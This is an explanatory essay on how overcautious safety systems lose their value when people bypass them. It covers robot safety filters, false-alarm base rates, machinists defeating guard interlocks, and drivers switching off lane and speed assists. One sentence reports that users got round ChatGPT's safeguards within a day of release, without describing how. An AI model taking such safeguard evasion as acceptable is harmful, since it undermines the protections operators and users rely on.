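# Why overcautious safety systems get switched off, and whether probabilistic guarantees help

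## Worst-case guarantees and what they cost

A safety system watches for dangerous situations and blocks, delays or warns about actions that could lead to them. Examples include smoke detectors and the software that stops a warehouse robot when somebody walks in front of it. Such a system can miss a real hazard (a false negative), or it can raise a false alarm (a false positive) by warning, blocking or refusing when there is no danger. Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, which seems clearly worthwhile because a miss may kill someone, while a false alarm is only annoying.

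Someone annoyed by a smoke detector can take out its battery. A bypass is any act that removes a safeguard's effect, whether by switching the system off, muting it, physically defeating it or approving its warnings without reading them. A bypassed system catches nothing, so a system with a very high catch rate can protect people less than a laxer one that they leave running. Engineers working on safety in factories, cars, air traffic control, hospitals and software all have to work out when this happens, and some now propose systems that accept a small, stated probability of failure in return for fewer interruptions.

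### What the promise covers

A worst-case guarantee is a promise that no failure occurs under any condition within a stated set of assumptions. For example, ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop before an obstacle, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. At 20 metres per second, that is about 29 metres on dry asphalt with μ at 0.7, and 68 metres on a slippery road with μ at 0.3. An engineer who wants the car never to hit an obstacle on any road with friction of 0.3 or more must make it brake 68 metres away, even on dry asphalt, because the car has no sensor that measures the friction ahead. The guarantee does not hold on ice with μ at 0.1, where the car needs just over 200 metres to stop.

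Robotics engineers apply this reasoning in a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it with a safe fallback if it looks dangerous. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one common design. Engineers write down the machine's equations of motion and a bound on disturbances, such as gusts or slipping wheels, then compute the states in which the machine can still avoid failure. The filter leaves commands alone inside that set and switches to a safety controller at its edge.

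The proof is by induction. The machine starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The filter allows an action only if the machine would end up in another such state under every disturbance within the bound. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback, which also leads to such a state. The fallback can therefore keep the machine safe at every later step. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) gives the formal version, which does not depend on the controller, so the guarantee holds even for a neural network whose actions nobody can predict.

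The guarantee still depends on a list of assumptions. Borquez and Fisac name the equations of motion, the map of free space, the bound on disturbances and the perception software, and they call the conditions under which all of these hold the operational design domain. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies a filter to motor racing, treats that domain as a kind of social contract between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers, because it sets out when the robot has to be safe. *Physical AI* adds that the filter needs fresh estimates of the machine's position with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's own calculation fails. A designer can check some of this in advance, but not the friction of a particular road on a future day, and Borquez and Fisac concede that a deployed system cannot in general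 detect when its assumptions have stopped holding.

### Where conservatism comes from

On a dry road, the car in the example could safely drive on until 29 metres from the obstacle, but the filter brakes it at 68 metres. Conservatism is the share of safe actions that a safety system blocks, delays or warns about. Here, the blocked actions include every safe action the car could have taken in those 39 metres.

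A safety guarantee doesn't necessarily make a machine perform worse. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define a perfect filter as one that intervenes if and only if the proposed action would take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. They prove that a program learning by trial and error inside such a filter can in the long run do as well as the best safe strategy. In their simulated tests, the learner committed no safety violations during training and ended up matching or beating learners without a filter.

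The theorem assumes that the engineer has a perfect filter, but for most machines nobody has one. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, note that the exact computation scales badly with the number of variables, so practical filters approximate it, and careful approximations err towards blocking. Their filter samples a batch of possible future manoeuvres and overrides the controller only if all of them end in failure. They call a filter ε-restrictive if, whenever it intervenes, the chance of drawing a safe manoeuvre from its sampling distribution was at most ε. At ε = 0, it intervenes only when no safe path remains. This quantifies excess caution, which most safety systems cannot do.

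Wide assumptions also make a filter conservative, and better computation does not change that. Even a perfect filter for all roads with friction above 0.3 brakes at 68 metres on a dry one. Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, object to the usual practice of capping only the size of a disturbance, because the filter must then prepare for a gust that blows at full strength forever. When real disturbances are large but brief, this causes needless braking. In their simulations, wider bounds made the older filters safer but also made them intervene more, while filters whose bounds were below the peak disturbances allowed collisions. Their alternative caps the total disturbance over time. It was as safe as the safest of the older filters and intervened less, although a cap on the total is also an assumption.

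Designers often cannot truthfully give a bound on the disturbances a system will face. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) observes that most work on safe control assumes known disturbance bounds, that such bounds are uncommon in practice, and that relying on them leads to overly conservative behaviour. If sensor noise follows a bell curve, every finite bound leaves some probability outside it. A worst-case guarantee for a machine with such a sensor still carries a probability of failure, because its assumptions may not hold, and usually nobody states that probability.

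Borquez and Fisac measured how much safety filters slow a simulated race car. Its controller, a neural network trained on gentle corners, had to drive 60 laps on tracks with sharp ones. Without a filter, the car crashed in 45 laps and took 23.6 seconds a lap on those it completed. It never crashed with a permissive or a conservative filter, but laps took 30.4 seconds with the permissive one and 31.4 with the conservative one. Adding either filter therefore slowed the car far more than choosing the conservative filter over the permissive one. When the researchers cut the tyre grip by over 40% without adjusting the filters for it, the car still completed every lap with the conservative filter but crashed ten times with the permissive one.

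The conservative filter was a second a lap slower, which brought no benefit while the assumptions held, but it prevented a crash when they failed. A driver who had only seen the grippy track would be justified, on that evidence, in calling it a waste. A third version, which became more conservative whenever the network's surroundings were unfamiliar, avoided crashes in both conditions at close to the permissive filter's pace. These are preliminary results from one simulator, and the corners where the network's uncertainty was high happened to be the ones where low grip mattered.

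### Thresholds without a proof

Most everyday safety systems use a miss-nothing threshold, a setting chosen to catch nearly every hazard, with no proof that it does. According to *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016), designers usually follow a fail-safe approach and try to minimise misses, so most decision aids lean towards false alarms.

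In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) distinguish proof from testing for AI systems. They count as a guarantee either a formal proof that a system meets its safety specification for all inputs, relative to a mathematical model of the world, or a sound upper limit on the probability that it does not. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, provides neither, because the testers may miss bad behaviour that the system is capable of. Their example is ChatGPT, which underwent months of evaluation, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

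The distinction between worst-case guarantees and tuned thresholds determines what each case can be evidence for. A fixed machine guard comes close to a physical worst-case guarantee, because no hand can reach the blade while the guard is in place. Some robots and self-driving cars use filters backed by proofs, while others rely on tuned caution. Lane-keeping, speed warnings and automatic braking in cars, the altitude warning at Guam, hospital monitor alarms, prescription warnings and language model refusals all rely on thresholds. A permission prompt in a coding agent guarantees that certain actions wait for a click, but not that the user thinks before clicking. Chance constraints and conformal prediction offer probabilistic guarantees instead of absolute ones. Chance constraints require a system to respect a safety limit with at least a stated probability, and conformal prediction uses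 past examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level.

Hospital monitors and language models have no formal guarantees, so how nurses and chatbot users respond to them is evidence of how people react to caution. It can't show that formal guarantees themselves drive people away. People probably react the same way to systems that do have guarantees, because someone whose work stops for no visible reason can't tell whether a guarantee was the cause, but this is an inference.

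### Why most warnings about rare hazards are false

The base rate is the share of checked situations that contain a real hazard. If it is one in 1,000, then 100,000 checks include 100 hazards and 99,900 safe situations. A strict setting might detect 99% of the hazards and raise a false alarm on 5% of the safe situations, while a relaxed one might detect 90% and raise a false alarm on 0.5%.

| | Strict setting | Relaxed setting |
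|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 99 | 90 |
| Hazards missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 1.9% | 15.3% |

About 98% of the strict setting's warnings are false. Relaxing it adds nine missed hazards and removes about 4,500 false alarms. Both settings could belong to the same detector with its threshold moved, because they imply nearly the same ability to separate safe situations from hazardous ones. In the textbook model, where the scores for each kind of situation form a bell curve, the strict setting implies a gap of 3.97 standard deviations between the two curves and the relaxed setting implies a gap of 3.86.

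Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, writes the relationship as a formula. If π is the base rate and LR (the likelihood ratio) is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, then the share of warnings that are real equals

1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR)).

The strict setting has a likelihood ratio of 19.8 and the relaxed one a ratio of 180. For half of all warnings to be real, the ratio must reach 99 when the base rate is 1%, and 999 when it is one in 1,000. A detector that catches 99% of hazards reaches 999 only if it raises a false alarm on fewer than one safe situation in 1,000. Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, where the base rate is typically 2–5% and the tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. Pollanen also proves that recalibrating a tool's scores, so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies,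 does not change the ratio, and so does not increase the share of warnings that are real.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) concluded in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that, because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms would be real, even from a sensitive detector with a low false alarm rate.

People respond less to alarms that are often false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites work by Sorkin and Woods from 1985 in which a person and an automated aid together outperformed the person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate was fairly low. False alarms can also make people distrust a system's all-clear signals. Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students look for the digit 3 in blurry pictures with help from a cueing system, and let them look again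 for a small penalty. When the experimenters presented the task as cancer screening, students with the false-alarm-prone system often looked again after its all-clear signals as well as after its alarms. When the same task was presented as a neutral sorting of tissue types, that wariness largely disappeared. The false-alarm-prone system in this experiment was right in 60% of its alarms, about thirty times the share under the strict setting above, so the students faced a mild version of the problem.

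### Disuse, and the forms it takes

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) gave researchers much of their vocabulary for how people use automation. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley argued that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, and that these result from designers setting the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

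A laxer threshold can lead to misuse, in which people rely too heavily on the system. People who seldom hear a warning may stop watching for hazards themselves, and then nobody notices the ones the system misses.

Disuse in this sense concerns operators, but overcautious systems also fail in ways that involve other people. Most obviously, someone may disable the system by turning it off or breaking it. In habitual override, the system stays on but the person dismisses or approves whatever it raises, so the logs show full use even though the system provides almost no protection. A customer may choose another product, and the maker sees a lost sale but may never connect it with safety. The company or authority that runs the system may also withdraw it, which removes the protection even from people who had no complaint.

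### Protection delivered

A simple model of the tradeoff between caution and bypass defines a system's protection as the share of time it is in use multiplied by the share of hazards it catches while in use. Time when people approve warnings without reading them counts as time out of use. With invented numbers, a strict system that catches 99% of hazards but is in use half the time delivers 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.50. A relaxed system that catches 90% and is in use 85% of the time delivers 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77. The relaxed system misses ten times the share of hazards while in use, but it stops about 50% more hazards overall.

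The relaxed system catches more hazards overall if the ratio of its use to the strict system's use is greater than the ratio of the strict system's catch rate to the relaxed system's. Here the catch-rate ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so a rise in use from 50% to just over 55% would be enough. A system that catches 90% of hazards and is always on beats a perfect system that is on less than 90% of the time. Whether use would rise with fewer false alarms depends on how people respond, which can't be calculated from these rates.

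Hearing protection offers a check on the multiplication. *Removal of hearing protectors severely reduces protection*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a worker whose earmuffs reduce noise by 25 decibels but who removes them for two minutes in an hour. The protection over the hour drops to 14 decibels. The model gives the same answer when applied to sound energy. The earmuffs block 99.7% of it for 96.7% of the time, or 96.4% overall, which is a reduction of 14.4 decibels. A perfect protector with the same two-minute gap would reach only 14.8 decibels, so 15-decibel earplugs worn throughout would do better than either.

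One reason people take off hearing protectors is that they block too much sound. AIHA (2021), an industrial hygiene association, quotes the epidemiologist Elizabeth Masterson, who says that workers need devices that do not overprotect, so that they can hear speech and other signals. HSE's *Hearing protection* advises employers to target the use of protectors rather than take a blanket approach.

The share of time in use also needs measuring, because people report it inaccurately. *Noise Exposure and Hearing Protection Use Among Construction Workers in Washington State* (2004) followed apprentices in nine trades. Nearly half said in a questionnaire that they "always" wore hearing protection. During measured shifts, those workers wore it for about a third of the time that the noise was above 85 decibels.

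The model's main weakness is that it treats every hour as equally dangerous. The people who switch a system off may be experts on easy jobs, who lose little protection by doing so, or they may be hurried or reckless, and lose more. The formula should therefore use the share of hazards that arise while the system is on. If u is the share of time the system is in use, and hazards arise r times as often per hour with it on as with it off, that share is ur/(ur + 1 − u).

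Suppose r is the same for both systems in the invented example. If the hours without protection are three times as dangerous as the hours with protection, the strict system delivers 0.25 and the relaxed one 0.59, so the simple model understated the relaxed system's advantage. If they are a third as dangerous, the figures are 0.74 and 0.85. The strict system delivers more only if the hours with protection are more than about eight times as dangerous as the hours without, which would mean people were switching it off almost exclusively when that was safe.

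## Machine guards that workers defeat

A metal-cutting machine can take off a hand, so manufacturers usually enclose the cutter and fit the door with an interlock, a switch that prevents normal running while the door is open. In a common design, the manufacturer screws a metal tongue, called an actuator, to the door and mounts the switch on the frame. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the switch, and the controller allows the machine to run at full speed. Opening the door pulls it out, and the controller stops the machine or limits it to a slow set-up mode. If the cutter is slow to spin down, a lock can hold the door shut until it stops.

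Like a fixed guard, an interlocked door comes close to a worst-case guarantee, because the cutter can't turn at full speed while anyone can reach it. The worker doesn't have to be careful, and no sensor has to detect a hand. The guarantee assumes that the switch and controller work, that nobody is inside the enclosure, and that the tongue in the switch is attached to the door. A worker can break the last assumption by unscrewing the tongue from the door and leaving it in the switch. The controller then registers a closed door even when the door is open. Safety engineers call this defeating the guard.

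The interlock is also very conservative because it responds only to the position of the door. It stops the machine whether someone is looking in from a metre away or reaching towards the cutter.

### Jobs that need the door open

When a part keeps jamming, a worker needs to watch the mechanism move to find the cause. The worker may not see much with the guard door shut, but opening it stops the machine. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that fault clearance, set-up and repair generally all require movements that workers can observe and control precisely. If the manufacturer provides no adequate safe mode for this, workers have an incentive to defeat the guard.

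Some set-up jobs are impossible with the guard working. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes a computer-controlled machine that a firm used to finish large one-off moulds to within a hundredth of a millimetre. For each mould, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand to the zero point, a reference position for the cutting program. The mould surrounded the cutter on several sides, so the operator couldn't see well enough through the window and had to open the door. With the door open, the machine allowed at most 50 revolutions per minute, but the cutter needed at least 5,000 to avoid being ruined when it touched the metal. The investigators found an actuator left permanently in the door switch, which allowed every movement at full speed with the door open.

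Lathes had the same problem. European standards at the time limited them to 50 revolutions per minute with the door open, but finding the zero point required about 1,000, and smoothing a part with emery cloth required more. Apfeld and colleagues concluded that the standards conflicted with the needs of practical work.

### How often workers defeat guards

These cases come from a study by the German accident insurers that included two surveys. In one, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety professionals, estimated what share of protective devices workers in metalworking firms defeated. On average, they estimated just under 37%, with 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*). Safety professionals employed by the firms gave a lower figure of just under a third.

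In the other survey, inspectors documented 202 defeated machines, mostly found on routine visits, and questioned the operators. Defeating a guard had taken 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases had not required a specially made or purchased tool or key. Respondents said 90% of the bypasses were quick to reverse. Yet in 69% of cases, workers who had defeated a guard for a particular job left it defeated during automatic running, so the guard was out of use for much longer than the job required. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety professionals rated it at 4.2. The researchers attributed the gap to experience, since operators who work on a defeated machine every day usually see nothing go wrong.

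DGUV's research institute ran a broader survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents from many industries. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. In wood and metal firms, the estimated total was 39.6%. Respondents most often named fault clearance as the occasion for defeating safeguards (63.3%), followed by set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%).

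All of these percentages are estimates rather than counts of machines. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media advertisements, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented. The fall from 37% to 27.2% doesn't show progress, because the older figure covers devices in metalworking and the newer one covers machines in all sectors. The newer survey's closest match to the older figure is the 39.6% for wood and metal firms, although 57.3% of respondents believed the problem had declined over the previous decade.

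Reports of defeat varied widely by type of safeguard. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, and 32.1% said so of fixed guards. For light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats, the figure was 14.9%. According to DGUV, this is because people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. A light barrier, for example, stops the machine when someone crosses a beam, so the worker has no door to open and nothing blocking the view.

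We would expect this pattern if workers bypass guards because they get in the way, but it could have other causes. A door switch is easy to defeat with a spare tongue, while a light barrier may take more skill. Interlocked doors may also be more common, which would give respondents more chances to see defeated ones. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Bad guards or lax managers

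Workers may defeat guards because their managers let them. In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company. In companies that tolerated the practice, workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Permanent bypasses were almost twice as common in the tolerant companies (10.9% against 5.7%). In those companies, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by a defeated guard, compared with 17.9% in the others.

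If tolerance caused the whole difference, ending it would remove about three in ten of the defeated safeguards in tolerant companies. The rest would remain, because even companies whose managers did not tolerate the practice had a rate of 22.9%. Tolerance probably doesn't cause the whole difference, though. The survey counted a company as tolerant if a superior had known of a case, and superiors are more likely to know of one where there are more cases. Tolerant companies also considered the problem less often when buying machines, so they may own machines with worse guards.

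The 2006 study has more direct evidence about design. Workers had defeated guards on 100 of the 202 machines for automatic running, which included small adjustments and clearing jams, and 60 of those 100 machines had no safe way to do the manual work involved. Workers had defeated guards on 82 machines for set-up and other special tasks, and 63 of those 82 had no safe way to do the tasks. A manager who enforced the guards on such machines would have had to give up the work or find another way to do it.

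These counts are weak evidence because the inspectors recorded only defeated machines. If 60% of all machines lacked a safe way to do manual work, finding the same share among defeated ones would not help explain why workers defeated them. The same problem affects the researchers' suggestion that bypassing increased after European machinery rules became binding in 1995. They suspected that manufacturers, unsure how to comply, had enclosed their machines. Of the defeated machines, 58% dated from 1995 or later, but we can't tell whether that share is high without knowing the ages of all the machines in use.

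A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems, because the managers are the same for every machine. A safety officer at Meissner, a German maker of foundry tools, told the researchers that workers occasionally defeated the guards on enclosed milling machines during set-up if the machines lacked special operating modes. On machines with those modes, they could do the same work without a bypass. Meissner confiscated the home-made door contacts that workers used and threatened repeat offenders with disciplinary action. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that strictness alone does not stop people bypassing a guard that makes their job much slower.

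Management still matters, because a missing operating mode can explain why a worker defeats a guard for set-up but not why it stays defeated for the rest of the day. Of the 100 machines whose guards were defeated for automatic running, 40 had a safe way to do the manual work. Some of those guards slowed the work or restricted the view, but a supervisor could have refused to accept that as an excuse. EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* quotes Stefan Otto, who wrote the newer survey report, as saying that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly guards. The evidence fits the view that design gives workers most of their motive to defeat guards, while managers influence how many do so and for how long.

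### Rating the incentive to bypass

DGUV's institute turned the 2006 findings into a matrix that a designer or buyer can fill in before anyone has defeated anything. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) sets out the method. The assessor takes one protective device at a time and lists every task that people do on the machine, including cleaning and fault clearance. For each task, someone who knows how to operate the machine answers two yes-or-no questions:

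1. Is the task permitted in the operating mode that people use for it?
2. Can they do it without defeating the device?

If either answer is no, the incentive is high and the assessment of that task ends. If both are yes, the operator imagines the machine without the device and rates each possible benefit as none (0), slight (+) or clear (++). The incentive is low if every rating is 0 and "present" if at least one is + or ++. The version in Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a chart from a manufacturer of safety switches, lists eleven benefits, including faster work, better visibility, greater precision and fewer interruptions.

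The mould-finishing machine is an example. The first row below follows from the facts of the case. The second and third use invented but plausible ratings. The second also assumes that the firm adds a mode in which the cutter can turn fast enough with the door open while the operator holds down an enabling switch, a button that stops the movement when released.

| Task and mode | Permitted? | Possible without defeat? | Benefits of defeat | Incentive |
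|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the zero point, existing set-up mode | Yes | No | Not rated | High |
| Finding the zero point, added mode | Yes | Yes | More convenient (+), other benefits 0 | Present |
| Automatic cutting, door shut | Yes | Yes | All 0 | Low |

The method rates the whole guard by its worst task and forbids averaging across tasks, so this guard rates "high" before the change and "present" after it. Machining one mould took about five hours, and the operator needed the door open only to find the zero point, so an average weighted by time would have made the guard look nearly perfect. But an operator who defeats the guard for that one step may well leave it defeated for the remaining hours. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, by Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, describes industrial case studies of a related tool with 72 possible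 incentives. It reports feedback that incentives can vary enormously from one activity to another, which is another reason not to average.

The matrix does not predict how many workers will defeat a guard. DGUV says that where the incentive is "present", the outcome also depends on individual workers' frustration and the company's culture. The three levels are also crude, because one slight convenience and several large time savings receive the same rating. DGUV regards a machine rated at the high level as unsafe and says it does not meet the requirements for the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell machines in the European Union. About half of the defeated machines in the 2006 study carried that mark.

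### What ISO 14119 asks of designers

According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, a page about the institute's online version of the matrix, the method became part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. ISO's 2007 amendment to the standard had already required designers to prevent people from defeating interlocks "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". It tied the effort required to the likelihood of an attempt and the resulting risk, and noted that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation. The current, third edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024).

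In Pilz's chart, based on the European version of the standard, the designer first applies the basic rules for choosing and fitting an interlock, then checks for an incentive to defeat it. If there is one, the designer tries to remove or reduce it by changing the design or adding an operating mode. If that is impossible, the designer must make the interlock harder to defeat. One way is to use a coded switch, which accepts only an actuator with a matching code. If the coding is weak, the designer must attach the parts permanently and also either hide them, put them out of reach, or have the controller monitor the actuator's identity. If the code is unique, permanent attachment is enough.

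The order matters because making a guard harder to bypass does not remove the reason for bypassing it. Euchner, which makes safety switches, commented in the 2006 report that trying to make a switch completely tamper-proof would only start a hopeless race against the operators' creativity. Apfeld and colleagues also expected that, as long as people could run a machine only by defeating its guard, stronger switches would just change how they defeated it.

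### Special modes and smarter sensors

A special operating mode gives workers a legitimate way to do the job that the guard blocks. In one such mode, the door is open, the machine's speed and movements are restricted, and the operator has to hold an enabling switch. The worker is less protected than behind a closed door but much better protected than at a machine whose guard has been defeated. This mode doesn't suit jobs that need both hands, such as smoothing a part with an emery board, because the worker can't also hold the switch. Adding a mode later can require a new controller, so it is better to ask for one when ordering the machine.

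The firm with the mould-finishing machine preferred a mode called process observation, which needs no enabling switch and turns off most of the safeguards. The rules allowed this mode only where a firm could show it was unavoidable. Apfeld and colleagues found that people often misused it where it was available, and warned that without training and discipline it could quickly become the only mode anyone used. That would be much the same as defeating the guard, but through a mode the manufacturer provided.

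Sensors can instead reduce the number of unnecessary stops. DGUV suggests that a light curtain may suit a machine better than a door if workers often have to reach in. Camera systems distinguish human limbs from tools and workpieces, so the machine keeps running while material moves through the danger zone and stops when a person enters it. In the newer survey, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards" as a measure that particularly helps to prevent bypassing. These safeguards include such cameras, as well as controllers that detect a defeated guard. Clear commitment from management came second, with 66.9%. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how much either measure reduces bypassing.

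A camera that recognises people also provides a weaker guarantee than a door, because it can miss a hand or recognise it too late, whereas a closed door keeps the hand out without having to detect it. The camera may still protect more people if workers leave it on, depending on its miss rate and how often they would have defeated the door. A camera can't replace the door on machines where the door also stops flying metal chips and pieces of broken tools.

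## Lane-keeping, speed warnings and automatic braking in cars

Carmakers can't enclose the hazards on a road, so the car's software uses cameras, radar and maps to estimate where the lane is, what the speed limit is and what lies ahead. It then warns the driver, nudges the steering or brakes. Drivers who dislike this can often turn the feature off with a button.

### How each feature decides to act

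A lane system uses a camera to find the painted lines or the edge of the road. If the car is about to drift across, a lane departure warning beeps or vibrates the seat or steering wheel. Lane departure prevention, often called lane-keeping assist, steers the car back. But crossing a line is often safe. On a narrow street, a driver may have to cross the centre line to get past parked cars. Which?, a British consumer organisation, interviewed a 75-year-old driver in Greater Manchester who was terrified when her car "corrected" her steering as she did this. Winding roads, roadworks and faded markings can also set off unnecessary warnings and corrections, according to *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025).

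Speed warnings depend on the car's information about the limit, which comes from a camera that reads road signs, a map database, or both. The system can pick up a sign meant for a parallel road, an unofficial sign or a digital one. Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for British insurers, tested several models. *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* (Doyle, 2026) reports that the worst car displayed the wrong limit at about one in four of the places where the limit changed, and the best at about one in ten. Some cars displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph.

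Official tests measure accuracy over the distance travelled, which can hide these errors. Suppose the limit changes 20 times on a 20-mile journey, and the car gets five of the changes wrong but corrects itself after a fifth of a mile each time. It scores 95% even though it misses a quarter of the changes, which is where drivers are most likely to notice an error.

Automatic emergency braking has to predict a collision early enough to prevent it. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the warning time a car needs grows in proportion to speed. With hard braking at 0.9 g on a dry road, it must start braking about 0.6 seconds from impact at 40 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 80 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. At higher speeds, the car therefore has to start braking while the driver still has time to steer round the obstacle or a pedestrian may still step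 back. Some false alarms happen simply because the car misidentifies what is ahead. A Which? journalist reported that one test car braked for a crossroads that did not exist.

### What inspectors found at dealerships

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, has checked whether safety systems were switched on in cars brought to dealers for servicing. In its first such study, which covered only Hondas, a third of the cars had lane departure warning switched on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) covered 983 cars from nine manufacturers and found that 51% had their lane systems switched on.

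IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), which covered nearly 2,400 cars in the Washington, D.C., area, found lane systems switched on in 87% of cars, up from 51%. Front crash prevention, meaning collision warning or automatic braking, was on in 96%, up from 93%. If lane systems had otherwise stayed the same, their increased use would have raised the protection they delivered by about 70%.

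Inspecting cars avoids relying on drivers' memories, but it works only if the car keeps its setting between drives, as all the lane systems in the 2017 study did. If a lane system switches back on at every start, an inspector may find it on even though the owner turns it off for every drive. Both samples also leave out owners who don't have their cars serviced at dealers, who may have different habits.

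### Why more drivers left lane systems on

Gentler alerts are one plausible reason for the increase. In the 2017 study, 54% of the warning systems that vibrated were on, compared with 46% of those that beeped. By 2024, four of the six carmakers in the study mainly used vibration or let the driver choose it, and activation rates for the other two were substantially lower. But if the type of alert caused the eight-point gap in 2017, changing every car from beeps to vibration would explain less than a quarter of the 36-point rise.

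The systems also began to do more than warn. Warning-only systems were the most common type in the earlier study and the least likely to be on, but made up just 1% of the later sample. Among cars that could steer themselves back into the lane, 76% had that function on and another 11% had only the warnings on.

Manufacturers also made lane systems harder to turn off. Most of those in the 2017 study had a button, but drivers of the Volvo XC90 had to go through several steps in a menu. The system was on in 86% of those Volvos. The later study found almost the same rate across all cars, just over half of which used menus. The XC90 is weak evidence that menus caused most of the improvement, because it was the only model of its kind in the earlier sample, its system steered as well as warned, and people who choose a Volvo may care more about safety than other drivers do. IIHS found again in 2024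 that systems with a menu setting were more likely to be on, but carmakers changed several things at once, so its figures can't show how much each change contributed.

IIHS notes that drivers can't disable front crash prevention in many current designs, so the 96% figure is poor evidence that they like it. Drivers probably do find it less annoying than lane alerts, because it acts only when a crash seems imminent. Ian Reagan, who led the 2017 study, said that lane alerts can go off fairly often in normal driving when there is no immediate danger.

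Putting an off switch in a menu is like making a machine guard harder to defeat, but it seems to work better, perhaps because an annoying lane alert doesn't stop a driver from getting to work, while a closed guard door may stop a machinist from doing the job. A menu doesn't make the alerts more useful, though. A driver who doesn't bother to find the setting may learn to ignore them, and an inspector who checks the setting at a dealership would still count that car as protected.

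Speed warnings show a much bigger difference between types of alert. IIHS found that visual warnings were switched on in 71% of cars and audible warnings in 14%. To prevent as much speeding overall, an audible warning would therefore need to be about five times as effective as a visual one when switched on. It might be considerably more effective, because drivers can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Not everyone whose audible warning was off had necessarily rejected the sound. IIHS recommends delivering cars with speed warnings already on, which suggests that some arrive with them off, and some owners may never have activated theirs.

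IIHS suggests starting with a visual alert and adding sound or vibration only if the driver doesn't slow down. It also suggests setting the warning threshold as a percentage of the speed limit. With a fixed allowance of 10 mph, someone can drive at 30 mph in a 20 mph zone, 50% over the limit, without a warning. A 10% allowance triggers the warning at 22 mph there and at 77 mph on a 70 mph road. A percentage threshold therefore allows some harmless speeding on fast roads without giving up protection near pedestrians.

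### Why surveys give such different numbers

In surveys, many more drivers say they turn these systems off. In a January 2025 Which? survey of 1,561 British car owners, 54% said they turned off at least one of five driver assistance features at least some of the time. The figure was 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane-keeping and 34% for emergency braking. Most of those who disabled speed assistance said they didn't need it, while half of those who turned off lane-keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

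Smy reports in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* that the insurer AAMI found almost one in five Australian drivers had turned off some of their assistance features. Lane systems were the most unpopular, turned off by 45% of that group, or about 9% of all drivers. Smy also writes that 16% of drivers had turned off automatic braking. This must be 16% of the same group, or about 3% of all drivers, because otherwise more drivers would have turned off braking than lane-keeping. Haghani and colleagues write that nearly 45% of drivers have turned off lane-keeping, which can't be true of Australia if only one in five drivers there has turned off anything.

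The wording of the questions doesn't explain why the British total is so much higher. If anything, asking whether somebody has ever turned a feature off should produce a higher number than asking whether they do so some of the time. The cars may differ. Which? says most British cars use software designed to meet European Union rules as well, and those rules require speed assistance, the most unpopular feature in its survey. The respondents also differ, because AAMI surveyed its own claimants, who have a reason not to tell their insurer that they switched off automatic braking.

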